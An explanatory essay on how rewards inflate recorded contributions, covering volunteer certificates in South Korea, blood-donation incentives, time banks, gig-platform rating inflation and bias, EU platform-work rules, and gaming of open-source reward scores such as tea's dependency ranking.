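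Meritown compares poorly with the Census Bureau. The Census Bureau invents records to correct a known undercount, and it publishes its error rates. Meritown's staff had a reason to alter records in one direction only, so the errors add up instead of canceling out. Liu and boyd recommend a higher standard of evidence when more depends on the record. A decision about one person's eligibility for health cover, for instance, requires tighter checks than a statistical summary. Meritown used volunteering records for both purposes. The same hours made the campaign look successful, raised residents' scores and helped government employees qualify for promotion.

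### Certificates in South Korea

South Korea attached a much larger reward to volunteering. Admissions there are fiercely competitive, and a poor service record could harm a student's application to high school or university. A 1995 education reform made community service compulsory for middle and high school students, and from 1996 the government guideline was 20 hours a year. Students had to bring their school proof from the organization they had helped. Researchers had put youth volunteering at 13.6% before the rule, and by 2000 about 87% of adolescents were taking part.

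Some of those hours were fictitious. Around the time universities were bringing in admissions officers, Kang, a high school student, interviewed students for *Volunteer Activities Distorted for College Admission*, a column in the Korea Times. One had spent an hour or two helping at a center for the elderly during a school trip, donated the money left over from the trip, and received a certificate for 20 hours. Another got 24 hours for listening to lectures at a three-day leadership camp. A student who handed out anti-drug leaflets said some volunteers had gone off to play and still received their hours.

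These are a few anonymous stories collected by a schoolmate, and they don't show how common the practice was. The officials Kang interviewed are more informative, because they admitted they could not check. A youth center in Seoul had about 120 affiliated organizations and could not review every certificate. At Chung-Ang University, regular admissions considered only whether an applicant had done 20 hours. Its admissions officers also considered what the work had been, but they had about a thousand applicants and could not confirm the content or the hours.

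An organization that signs a generous certificate loses nothing and keeps a willing helper. The student gains an advantage, the school gets a complete file, and nobody the university deals with has a reason to object. As in Meritown, everyone who handles the record benefits from a high number.

### What happened when the reward went away

The government later withdrew most of the reward. Schools stopped entering outside volunteering as a special achievement in students' records, and only activities organized by the school still counted. According to the Korea Volunteer Center's *2026 National Report on Volunteering in Korea* (2026), compulsory service ended in 2019. Asia Business Daily's *Volunteer Numbers Halved... Welfare Institutions Struggling with Staff Shortages* uses data from the center's online register, the 1365 Volunteer Portal, to give the number of people who volunteered at least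 once in 2019 and in 2024 up to December 5. Subtracting teenagers from the total gives a comparison group.

| People who volunteered at least once | 2019 | 2024, to December 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 2,067,438 | 360,729 | −83% |
| Everyone else | 2,123,110 | 1,679,344 | −21% |
| Total | 4,190,548 | 2,040,073 | −51% |

If volunteering had fallen at the same rate among teenagers as among everyone else, about 1.64 million teenagers would have volunteered in 2024, almost 1.3 million more than actually did. A high school teacher told the newspaper that students used to volunteer, even if reluctantly, to get into college, but now they ask why they should when it no longer helps.

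The missing weeks of December make little difference. Asia Business Daily's *Increased but still at 60% of pre-COVID levels... "More volunteers needed"* gives a full-year total of 2,183,741 people, 143,668 more than the count without those weeks. Even if all 143,668 were teenagers, the fall among teenagers would still be 76%.

The pandemic is a more serious complication because it arrived within months of the policy change. It closed schools and kept visitors out of nursing homes, which may have affected students more than adults. *Changes in Volunteering Landscape in South Korea During COVID-19* (2026) tracked the decline using 4.7 million portal records from 2019 to 2022. Volunteering dropped sharply after major outbreaks and recovered with vaccination and looser rules, while youth participation fell significantly after compulsory student service was suspended. That timing points to the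 policy as a cause of the youth decline, but the records cannot show what the same students would have done without the pandemic.

Britain also went through the pandemic but did not make South Korea's change to admissions. Civil Society's *Volunteering rates increase but still failing to meet pre-pandemic levels* (2026) reports that the share of British adults who volunteered for a group or club every month fell from 23% in 2019–20 to 18% in 2025–26. That is a fall of about a fifth, close to the 21% fall among Koreans who were not teenagers. A survey of British adults is only roughly comparable to a Korean register, but it makes it harder to attribute the 83% fall among Korean teenagers, still visible in 2024, to the pandemic.

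The fall in the number of teenagers explains even less. The number of births differed by less than a tenth between the two groups' birth years, although South Korea's birth rate has been low for decades.

Changes in recording could explain much more. A student whose outside volunteering no longer counts has little reason to register it, and a school can organize activities that never reach the portal. The national survey, which does not depend on registration, shows a much smaller decline. The share of people who had volunteered was 16.1% in 2019, 8.4% in 2021 and 14.4% in 2025, which left it only about a tenth below its 2019 level. The number of people on the portal was still down by nearly half, at 2.2 million, according to the official count in Seoul Shinmun's *행안부, ‘2026 대한민국 자원봉사 현황’ 발간* (2026). Teenagers are a small part of the population, so a collapse among them would move the national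 rate by only a few points. Even so, the gap between the two sources suggests that the portal figures overstate the fall in volunteering.

Some of the students who once came for the certificate did real work, and that help was lost when they stopped coming. A center for older people in Seoul told Asia Business Daily that it used to meet most of its recruitment targets but now had almost no applicants, so it had cut programs that needed volunteers. A center for disabled people had trouble finding anyone to visit severely disabled people at home.

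Kwon Sungki, a former university president, argues in Asia Business Daily's *Character Education Through Volunteering* that the education ministry overreacted to a controversy over parents who used their privilege to improve their children's records. He compares the ministry's solution to abolishing cars because of car accidents. He proposes that schools and education offices run the programs themselves and record how students volunteered without awarding points. This might prevent the worst certificates, but parents would still know that admissions staff read the record.

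The Korean figures show how much recorded volunteering depended on the reward. Few teenagers had volunteered before 1996 either, so the figures are not evidence that the reward destroyed an older willingness to help. To test whether compulsion makes people less likely to volunteer later, researchers have to compare adults who faced it with similar adults who did not.

### Did compulsory service make better volunteers?

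Lee and Cnaan (2025), in *Is Mandatory Community Service a Catalyst for Civic Growth or Fruitless Servitude?*, used the start date of the Korean rule to make such a comparison. People born in 1977 had finished high school when the rule took effect in 1996, while people born in 1978 were in their final year. The two groups grew up in the same country at almost the same time. If adult volunteering changes smoothly across birth years but jumps between 1977 and 1978, the school requirement is a likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

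The data came from a 2019 national survey of 36,310 people. Most were too old or too young to help with the comparison, so Lee and Cnaan gave the most weight to those born closest to the cutoff. For the population as a whole, the estimated effect on volunteering was a fall of 0.8 percentage points, far too small to distinguish from chance.

Lee and Cnaan then divided people by education. Among those who had not gone beyond high school, the requirement raised the chance of volunteering as an adult by 7.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3 points. The predicted rate without the requirement was about 9%, so it increased volunteering in this group by roughly 80%. Other versions of the calculation gave increases of 10.7 to 14.2 points. When they repeated the analysis as if the requirement had begun with people born in 1976, 1977, 1979 or 1980, the effect disappeared, as it should if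 the requirement caused it.

Their explanation is that poorer students had rarely had a chance to volunteer, so even a dull compulsory program showed them how to do it. Better-off students had more chances at home. They may also have been better at getting around the requirement while they prepared for exams.

This is good evidence against the fear that compulsion puts people off for life, but the effect may be smaller than the estimate. The students born in 1978 had one year of school left, so they had to do 20 hours at most. It would be surprising if so few hours at age 18 still made such a difference at 41. The survey also had no information about respondents' childhoods, so Lee and Cnaan used the level of education people eventually reached as a stand-in for their background.

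Estimated volunteering among the better educated fell by 4.2 points, which Lee and Cnaan rightly treat as statistically indistinguishable from zero. But this group was nearly twice as large as the less educated group, so a 4.2-point fall would almost exactly cancel a 7.4-point rise among the less educated, which would fit the finding of no overall effect. The requirement may therefore have changed who volunteers without increasing the number of volunteers.

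The habit also did not spread to the rest of civic life. In a follow-up study, *Mandatory Community Service and Civic Engagement*, Lee and Cnaan (2025) tested for effects on trust in society, news reading and membership of local, non-governmental and political groups. They found only a 1.7-point rise in political group membership among the better educated, which was of borderline statistical significance. The long decline in participation continued among the people the rule covered. Helms (2013) and Yang (2017) had earlier found no lasting increase in volunteering from school requirements in Maryland (75 hours) and Ontario (40 hours), respectively.

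### Do rewards crowd out giving?

A school requirement combines a command with a reward, but the older worry is about rewards alone. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social policy scholar Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood would drive away people who give it out of goodwill, an effect economists call crowding out. Blood donation is useful for studying this effect because a nurse collects each pint, so a coordinator can't sign for a donation that never happened. Any change in the number of donations is therefore a change in behavior, unlike a change in Meritown's recorded hours.

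The best-known evidence for Titmuss comes from Sweden. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson (2008) invited students to become donors and randomly varied the offer. Among women, 52% agreed when offered nothing, but only 30% did when offered 50 kronor, about $7. When women could give the 50 kronor to charity, 53% agreed, which suggests that the payment put women off because they didn't want to seem to be doing it for the money. The offers made no significant difference among men. Each group was small, because only 262 students were split between three offers and two sexes. The experiment also measured only whether people signed up, not how much blood they later gave.

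Larger experiments with people who already donate have mostly found the opposite. In *Blood Donations and Incentives*, Goette and Stutzer offered rewards to some of more than 10,000 previous donors in Switzerland. Offering a lottery ticket raised the share who gave blood from 42% to about 47%, and worked best on less motivated donors. Offering a free cholesterol test had no clear effect.

In *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), Lacetera, Macis and Slonim studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and ran an experiment with gift cards. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them further, without raising the share of people whom the Red Cross had to turn away. But a substantial part of the increase came from donors who would otherwise have gone to a neighboring drive. A manager who judged each drive by its own count would have overestimated the effect of the gift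 cards, even though the count was accurate. In a later paper, the same economists found that the gift cards had no long-term effect, either by creating a habit of giving or by making people stop once the cards were gone.

In *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013) pooled the available trials and found no clear effect of financial rewards on whether people gave. The results are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on the kind of reward and the kind of person. Offering a small cash payment to someone deciding whether to become a donor can make donating look mercenary, while a gift card thanks a regular donor and perhaps gives them a reason to come that week.

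For a contribution score, crowding out seems most likely where the reward is trivial and visible, such as two points for ten hours of help. It seems unlikely to be the main danger when the stakes are high, since South Korea's requirement got most of the country's teenagers volunteering within a few years. The high stakes there made the records of volunteering less reliable. Blood donation largely avoids that problem because a nurse takes the blood and can confirm the donation.

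### Time banks

A time bank gives members one credit for each hour they volunteer, which they can later spend on an hour of help from someone else. All hours count the same, whether the member does a neighbor's accounts or walks a dog. In the simplest version, every credit one member earns is a credit another spends, so the books balance.

Time banks need members who are willing to ask for help, and volunteers are often better at offering it. If most members want to save their credits, few can earn any. British time banks stayed small in their early years. In *The Time of Our Lives*, Seyfang and Smith (2002) counted 36 active ones with an average of 61 participants, or fewer than 2,200 people nationwide. Participants had exchanged about 29 hours each.

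Japan's Fureai Kippu ("caring relationship tickets") let members save the hours they spend helping an elderly person and use them in their own old age, or pass them to a parent in another town. The person who receives the help today need not have earned any credits, so somebody else will have to provide the help that members are owed, perhaps decades later. Japan introduced compulsory long-term care insurance in 2000, which gave families another way to get some of the same help and made saved hours less necessary.

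How hard the credits are to honor depends on how many young people there will be. If 1,000 volunteers each bank 100 hours a year for 20 years, they are owed two million hours. If the next generation has only 600 volunteers, each must give about 167 hours a year for 20 years to repay them, and will expect repayment from a generation that may be smaller still. A government can guarantee the credits with money, but the program then becomes a pension scheme whose records are kept by volunteer coordinators.

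The reward for volunteering can be large. Under Beijing's 2022 rules, a volunteer earns one "time coin" for each hour of service to an elderly person, and someone who has saved 10,000 coins can enter a public nursing home in old age. At ten hours a week, that takes about 19 years. If a coordinator inflated the hours as much as the center that gave a Korean student 20 hours for two hours' work, a volunteer could qualify in less than two years.

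## Why do gig ratings drift towards five stars, and what does that cost workers?

Ratings on gig platforms have inflated, even though the person who receives the work gives the score. A passenger knows whether the driver was rude, and a client knows whether the code runs, so a rating should be a better proxy for contribution than an hour count signed by a coordinator with a quota. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. The paper uses detailed records from one of them, a large online labor market where clients hire freelancers for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry.

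### Happier clients or lower standards?

When a contract ends on this platform, the client rates the freelancer from one to five stars on each of six criteria, including skills, communication and keeping to the schedule. The platform combines these ratings into one score. A freelancer's reputation is the average score over all jobs, with better-paid jobs counting for more. An earlier draft of the study, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), reports that the average score rose from 3.74 stars at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and that the share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%.

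That rise alone doesn't prove inflation. Freelancers may have gained experience, weaker ones may have left, and the platform may have become better at matching people to jobs.

Filippas and colleagues could check the public star ratings against a second measure that clients had less reason to inflate. The platform also asked clients a private question, at first whether they would hire the same person again, and promised not to show the answer to freelancers or other clients. The table compares these private answers with the same clients' public scores.

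| Would you hire this freelancer again? | Share of clients | Gave four stars or more in public | Gave more than 4.75 stars in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 100% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 96% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 69% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 28% | 15.7% |

About 15% of clients were unhappy in private, but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Roughly half of the unhappy clients gave at least four stars. Almost no clients were pleased in private but harsh in public.

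In June 2014 the platform changed the private question to ask clients how likely they were to recommend the freelancer, on a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months the private scores fell while the public scores for the same contracts rose slightly, which opened a gap of 3.5 percentage points. Since clients were reporting less satisfaction in private, greater satisfaction can't explain the rise in their public scores.

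The private scores cover only a short period, so Filippas and colleagues studied the longer trend using the comments that clients write next to their stars. They trained a statistical model to predict stars from the words in early comments, then applied it to later comments to estimate how many stars the same words would have earned under the old standards. In this comparison, which has a slightly different starting point, actual scores rose from 3.96 to 4.86, while predicted scores reached only 4.25. Happier comments therefore account for 0.29 of the 0.90-star rise. The remaining 0.61 stars, or 67.7% of the rise, is the draft's estimate of inflation.

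The estimate has varied between versions. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), the first version, attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to inflation. The published version's abstract is less specific, attributing "much of" the rise to inflation, and this is the safest statement of the result. In *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Filippas says that scores rose and "it's not because people are more satisfied with what they receive". This is too strong, because even the 67.7% estimate leaves almost a third of the rise to be explained by satisfaction.

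Comments can inflate too. One client called a freelancer's work the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development. If clients now praise work more readily, the method underestimates inflation, so Filippas and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound.

The method could also overstate inflation, because a short comment is a noisy guide to how satisfied a client was, and a model trained on comments will tend to predict scores close to the old average. If clients had really become happier by 0.6 stars and the comments reflected half of that, the predicted score would rise by only 0.3, and the other half would look like inflation. The exact percentage is therefore doubtful, but the finding of inflation probably holds. Clients who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015, and it is hard to see how better freelancers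 could account for that.

### How sparing one worker raises the bar for the next

Filippas and colleagues attribute the rise to the guilt and trouble that a bad rating can cause the person who gives it. A client who gives two stars knows that the freelancer may lose work, and may feel guilty, expect an angry message, or need the freelancer's help again next month. The freelancer can't retaliate with a bad rating, because the platform reveals both sides' ratings at the same time. Even so, some clients find it easier to give a good score, so bad scores become rarer.

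Future clients judge a score by comparing it with the others they see. In early 2007 four stars was better than the average. Between 2014 and 2016 fewer than 9% of ratings were four stars or lower, so four stars had come to suggest poor work. A client who would once have given four stars for decent work now gives five, because four would hurt the worker. This raises the average further, until most scores are at the top of the scale.

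The study's formal model supports most of this explanation, though not the claim that each bad rating does more harm. In the model, clients can rate a job only as good or bad. They get some benefit from telling the truth, but they also bear part of the harm a bad rating does to the worker. A client lies when their share of the harm exceeds that benefit.

In this example, which uses illustrative values from Filippas and colleagues, a good job is worth $100 to the client and a bad one is worth nothing. Half of the workers do a good job 80% of the time, and the other half 20% of the time. Clients see a worker's latest rating and pay what they expect the next job to be worth.

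| | All clients tell the truth | All clients give good ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after a good rating | $68 | $50 |
| Pay after a bad rating | $32 | $32 |
| Penalty for a bad rating | $36 | $18 |
| Average pay of reliable workers | $60.80 | $50 |
| Average pay of unreliable workers | $39.20 | $50 |

In the model, the penalty for a bad rating halves as lying spreads, because a good rating loses value when more bad jobs receive one. A bad rating always leads to the same pay, since nobody gives one for good work. The harm can grow as scores inflate only if the scale has more than two grades, so that four stars can turn from praise into a complaint.

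The last two rows show that when every job in the model gets a good rating, reliable workers lose almost $11 a job and unreliable workers gain the same amount. This loss doesn't show up in the averages, because total pay stays the same and everybody's rating looks excellent.

### When private ratings became public

In March 2015 the platform began showing the average of each freelancer's private scores on their profile, which made it possible to test the explanation. It updated the average only after five new scores had come in, so freelancers still usually couldn't tell which client had given which score. Clients who feared only retaliation therefore had no reason to change their scoring, but those who didn't want to hurt the freelancer now had a reason to be generous, because future clients would see the average.

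The private scores began to rise immediately, but the tone of the written comments changed little. If the new information had raised scores by improving matches between clients and freelancers, the comments should have improved too. The result suggests that many clients inflate ratings out of kindness, or at least reluctance to harm someone. It doesn't rule out fear, since some clients may not have trusted the platform to keep them anonymous.

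Anonymity wasn't enough to prevent inflated ratings here, though it is the obvious remedy. Filippas and colleagues conclude that there is a tension between making ratings matter and keeping them informative. Frankel and Kartik reach a similar result for people who manipulate their own scores. In the labor market, though, the freelancers did not have to do anything, because the stakes changed how other people rated them. In the volunteer-hours example, the equivalent would be a coordinator who had no quota but inflated the hours because they liked the volunteers.

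Ratings rose similarly in a competing labor market, a home-sharing platform, a rental market for durable goods and a service that sends nearby providers to customers in six American cities. Filippas and colleagues had no private scores or comments from these platforms, so they could not calculate how much of each rise was inflation. Two earlier studies that they cite found that ratings on Amazon, where customers review products instead of people, became more negative over time. This fits the explanation that customers inflate ratings to avoid hurting a worker's income, but early buyers of a product may also like it more than later ones.

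Raters seem to learn to inflate scores from the people around them. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?* distinguishes newcomers, "inflators" and veterans among a platform's reviewers, and finds that newcomers who haven't yet absorbed its customs are less likely to inflate. Their ratings can hurt workers. A first-time passenger might give four stars for a perfectly good ride because four out of five sounds good, and that may be the only honest rating the driver gets that day and the only one that lowers their average.

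### How close to the top a worker has to stay

Ride-hailing and delivery apps use ratings to decide who can keep working. In 2015, an Uber driver with an average of 4.6 risked "deactivation", or losing access to the app. Uber averages a driver's last 500 ratings and sets a minimum for each city. DoorDash has used a minimum of 4.2 for its couriers.

A minimum average of 4.6 on a one-to-five scale leaves drivers little room for four-star ratings. A driver rated four by every passenger would be far below the minimum, and even one who got five stars from half of them and four from the rest would miss it, with an average of 4.5. Over 500 ratings, a driver can lose at most 200 stars and keep a 4.6 average. Fifty one-star ratings from furious passengers would use up all 200, and so would 200 four-star ratings from satisfied passengers who never give five.

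Chance matters more when there are few ratings to average. Suppose 7.5% of a driver's passengers give one star, some of them because of the traffic or the fare, and the rest give five. The driver's long-run average is 4.7, which is above the 4.6 threshold. Over any 100 ratings, the average still has a 13% chance of being below 4.6. Over 500 ratings the chance is less than 2%, but someone who drives for years goes through many runs of 500 ratings. A new driver can reach the threshold with a single one-star rating among the first ten.

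Removing such a driver is an exclusion error, since the driver's usual service meets the standard. The platform could reduce these errors by averaging over more rides, but it would then take longer to notice a driver who has become dangerous. Handling safety complaints separately would avoid much of this trade-off, because the platform can act on a report of an assault without waiting for the average to change.

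When ratings bunch near the top, small differences can also hurt workers who keep their jobs. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes an American restaurant chain whose managers judged servers by customer surveys scored from 0 to 10. Across 259,281 completed surveys from 25 restaurants, the median server averaged 8.75. A median server who lost a tenth of a point fell to the 42nd percentile, and one who gained a tenth rose to the 60th. Low ratings could mean fewer hours or worse shifts.

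Women's ratings at the chain were 0.8% lower than men's, after adjusting for experience, workload, sales skills and other differences. At the median, that is about 0.07 points, and a drop of 0.1 points lowers a server's rank by eight places in a hundred. The restaurants assigned customers to servers in rotation, so the gap did not arise simply because women got harder tables. An unmeasured difference in manner could still explain some of the gap, though the researchers tested for this by accounting for servers' past ratings.

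Rating inflation can benefit platforms. *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms* examines a digital platform that changed how it displayed ratings in one neighborhood, which raised the averages and made restaurants look more alike. Customers bought more as a result, but they tried fewer new sellers, and sales became concentrated on restaurants that were already popular. A newcomer who can't stand out with a good rating has to find another way to be noticed. The platform has little reason to correct the scores, because it earns more from the extra orders.

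Some design choices push ratings up further. According to Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars*, Uber decided to make riders explain any rating below five stars. An explanation can protect a driver from blame for a traffic jam, but it also means that giving an honest four stars takes several taps instead of the one needed for five.

### Protecting a rating, and buying one

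Workers can protect their ratings in several ways, many of which aren't gaming. A driver who offers water and a phone charger makes the ride a bit better, whereas asking for five stars at the end of the trip can only affect the rating. A freelancer can also avoid unclear projects and first-time clients, who are more likely to end up disappointed. The freelancer's ratings are still accurate, but the clients who most need help have more trouble finding it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of shift whenever pay depends on only part of a job.

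A business may change its name to escape a bad record. McDevitt (2011), cited in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2020), found that residential plumbing firms with many complaints were more likely to change their names. A gig worker whose identity the platform has checked can't escape a bad rating as easily, even an undeserved one.

The strongest evidence on bought ratings comes from products. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied firms that bought fake reviews. After the firms stopped, their products' average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose significantly, especially for new products. This suggests that most of the firms were selling low-quality products, because real customers should have been satisfied if the fake reviews had only helped good products get noticed.

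Buying ratings is harder in a labor market where only a paying client can leave one. Filippas and colleagues say that this fraud was not possible on the platform they studied, partly because it weighted each score by the value of the job, but it would be more accurate to call it expensive. Suppose a freelancer has earned $5,000 at an average of 4.5 stars and wants to reach 4.7. A friend posing as a client would have to pay for about $3,300 of jobs and rate them five stars. The freelancer could return the money privately, so the scheme would cost only the platform's commission, around $330 if it charged 10%. If every job counted equally, the friend could raise the average as much with a series of $10 jobs for a small fraction of that.

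### The earnings gap on a home-services platform

Ratings can be unfair even if nobody is gaming them. Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025) studied a platform in the United States and Canada where customers hire people for work in their homes, in *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*. Their data covered 100,759 completed jobs and nearly 70,000 customer ratings, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*. Under a five-star scale, non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79.

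Non-white workers' ratings averaged 0.07 stars lower than white workers', a gap of about 1.5% of the average rating, but they earned 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned. The platform used ratings to calculate pay, so a small drop could move someone into a lower pay bracket. White workers were also more likely to get a perfect score, by 3.5 or 3.9 percentage points (Rice Business gives both figures).

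The platform then replaced the stars with thumbs up or thumbs down, and the racial gaps in ratings and income disappeared. Because the platform did not announce the switch beforehand, customers could not have changed whom they hired, or when, in anticipation of it. This makes the before-and-after comparison more convincing.

Botelho and colleagues think that five-star scales leave room for small prejudices. A customer who would never call a good job bad may still give a non-white worker four stars and a white worker five for the same work. With only two options, that customer would give both a thumbs up. In experiments, participants rated identical work by white or non-white workers. The team reports in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* that those reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star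 scale. Using the two-option scale reduced this effect, as did keeping the five stars but telling participants to consider only whether the work was good or bad.

That last result suggests that the question customers think they are answering matters, as well as the number of rating options. It also connects the bias with inflation, because when almost everyone gets five stars, four is a penalty even if the customer means it as mild praise. On a platform with an average of 3.7, the same prejudice would move a worker down fewer places in the ranking.

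The study covers one platform, which had tied pay directly to ratings. A ride-hailing company that uses ratings mainly to remove drivers might see a smaller effect on income or a larger one on who keeps working. Customers who choose a worker from photographs can discriminate before there is any job to rate, and a new scale would not prevent that. Botelho and colleagues analyzed only male workers, and Ravanera says in *Changing the five star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism* that researchers still need to test for effects on discrimination by gender, age and disability. Rice Business describes the gap as disappearing for new workers specifically, so the result may not hold for people with a long record under the old scale. The study also does not show that a two-option scale would improve ratings in other ways. That would depend on how people game or inflate it and on how much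 detail is lost.

### The case for keeping ratings

Ratings let strangers trade with each other, and even an inflated rating can still be quite informative. In the table of private answers, only about 5% of clients who had publicly given a freelancer more than 4.75 stars said they would probably or definitely not hire that person again, compared with 57% of clients who had given a lower score. By then the platform's scale worked much like a thumbs up or thumbs down, and readers who knew that could learn a lot from it.

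Several ratings together are more informative than one. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) fits a model of buyers' behavior to eBay data. In the model, 25 transactions are enough to predict a seller's type with more than 95% accuracy. This suggests that eBay ratings are useful even though the median seller has 100% positive feedback. When nearly every seller is close to 100%, a score of 97% is bad, and a buyer who knows the usual range can avoid that seller. However, the result comes from a model, and eBay sellers make far more sales than a plumber or a tutor.

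Ratings can also protect workers from bad employers. Benson and colleagues studied Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where employers post small online tasks. An employer could keep a worker's output and refuse to pay for any reason, and the worker had no right to appeal. Many workers therefore used Turkopticon, an independent website where they rated employers.

In one experiment, Benson and colleagues set up 36 employers on Mechanical Turk and gave each 8 to 12 good ratings on Turkopticon, 8 to 12 bad ones, or none. Employers with good ratings recruited workers about 50% faster than those with none, and twice as fast as those with very bad ratings. They estimated that a badly rated employer would have to offer almost three times the pay to recruit as fast as a well-rated one.

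To test the accuracy of Turkopticon's employer ratings, researchers had one assistant choose tasks and another do them without knowing the employers' ratings. The employers offered about the same pay, but the second assistant earned 40% more per hour working for well-rated ones, whose tasks took less time and who were less likely to refuse payment. The ratings were a useful guide to who would pay, even though nobody had verified them.

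When Turkopticon's website crashed, workers moved away from good but little-known employers and towards good, well-known ones, which showed that the ratings had been helping small, honest employers compete.

Turkopticon may have escaped the worst of the inflation because its raters were warning fellow workers, and had little reason to feel sorry for an employer who refused to pay. A client who gives a freelancer a bad rating harms someone who may need the income, for the benefit of other clients the rater will never meet. This is an interpretation, since Benson and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of rater. In their first experiment, the 36 employers had no history, and about a dozen ratings were enough to create a reputation that changed how fast people came to work for them.

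### Wrongful removal and the EU's new rules

A worker who loses an account often has trouble finding out why, and more trouble proving that the decision was wrong. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that the employees' involvement was hardly more than symbolic and treated the removals as automated decisions under European data protection law.

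These drivers lost their accounts because of fraud alerts, not low ratings. A handful of lawsuits also can't show how often platforms remove people wrongly. Wrongful removals are even harder to count than other exclusion errors, because the platform holds the records and the worker can no longer log in.

The EU Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives workers more ways to challenge such decisions. It makes it easier for gig workers to claim employee status, and its rules on automated decisions also protect the genuinely self-employed. Platforms must tell workers what their automated systems monitor, including customers' ratings, and which factors matter most in the decisions. Workers may take their data, including their ratings, to another platform.

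The rules are strictest for removals. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give its reasons in writing, no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker may then ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation. At least every two years, platforms must also work with workers' representatives to evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers.

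Brookings similarly recommends that American workers know in advance which rating triggers a penalty and have a chance to contest the score. A server could then explain that the kitchen had caused the delay. This would help when a single rating is wrong and somebody remembers why. It would do less for a worker who has lost a few hundredths of a star on each of several hundred jobs, because no single rating would look wrong.

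The directive has the same limitation. It does not set a minimum rating or require platforms to correct scores for inflation or prejudice. If a manager closes a driver's account because the average is 4.5 and the minimum is 4.6, a human has made the decision and can give an accurate reason. The manager still doesn't know whether the driver was worse than others or had more passengers who consider four stars a good rating. The evaluations every two years may matter more than individual appeals, because a racial gap of 0.07 stars is visible only in the records of many workers.

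EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a driver generally can't yet rely on the new rules against a private company and has to use data protection law, as the drivers in Amsterdam did. The European Commission usually sends formal letters to late governments about two months after such a deadline, so it will probably list them in early 2027.

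## What happened when open-source work was paid by formula?

Open-source software looks like the easiest case for paying people by formula, because the work leaves a public record that a computer can read. A project's history shows who changed which line and when. Programmers share code in packages that others can build on, and each package includes a file listing the other packages it needs. A computer can use millions of these files to draw a dependency graph, a map of which packages rely on which others. Neither record depends on a coordinator who signs for hours to meet a quota or a client who gives five stars out of guilt.

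The record shows that a package exists and that another package lists it, but not whether either is useful. Publishing a package and opening an account are both free, so one person can create thousands of fake packages and accounts to raise a score. This is called a Sybil attack.

### Stars and T-shirts

The simplest counts were easy to inflate. Users of GitHub, the website that hosts most open-source projects, can give a project a star, and programmers and investors often treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. Some sellers offer stars in bulk. Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's records from 2019 to 2024 for suspicious patterns and reported the total in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*. Most of these stars promoted short-lived projects that spread malware. For other projects, bought stars attracted real ones for less than two months and then became a liability.

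Hacktoberfest, an annual event run by the cloud company DigitalOcean, counted proposed changes to code instead. In 2020 the company promised a T-shirt to the first 70,000 people who submitted four changes in October. Many people submitted changes that added a word or two to a project's introduction. Domenic Denicola, who helps maintain the HTML standard, complained of closing 11 spam submissions to a single project in one day. Within days DigitalOcean changed the rules to count only changes to projects that had opted in.

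Low stakes protect a score only if gaming it takes more effort than the prize is worth. A T-shirt is a very small prize, but a trivial change takes only a minute to make.

### How tea turned dependencies into a score

A dependency should be a better proxy than a star, because a programmer who builds on someone else's package risks their own program breaking if the package does. The tea protocol, a cryptocurrency project, set out to pay maintainers based on dependencies. Its co-founder Max Howell had created Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software, and made nothing from it, according to *What happened to tea* (2026).

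The protocol gives every package a score called teaRank, modeled on PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. PageRank scores a page highly if other pages link to it, especially high-scoring ones, and teaRank uses dependencies between packages instead of links. A maintainer claims a package by adding a file, tea.yaml, that points to their cryptocurrency wallet. Tea then distributes tokens in proportion to teaRank.

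A textbook version of PageRank, much simpler than tea's own formula, shows the weakness. If each dependent relies on only one package, then

score = 0.15 + 0.85 × (sum of the scores of the packages that depend on it)

A package with no dependents scores 0.15. If its owner publishes 100 empty packages that list it as their only dependency, each of those also scores 0.15, and the original's score rises to 0.15 + 0.85 × 100 × 0.15 = 12.9. That is 86 times its earlier score, even though the code hasn't changed and nobody new is using it.

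An owner who claims rewards for all 101 packages can do better still by linking them in a ring, with each package depending on the next and the last on the first. Every package then has the same score, s, where s = 0.15 + 0.85s, so s = 1.

| Arrangement of 101 empty packages | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| No links | 0.15 | 15.15 |
| 100 packages depend on one | 12.9 | 27.9 |
| Each depends on the next, in a ring | 1 | 101 |

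The ring earns almost seven times as much as the unlinked packages, for one extra line in each file.

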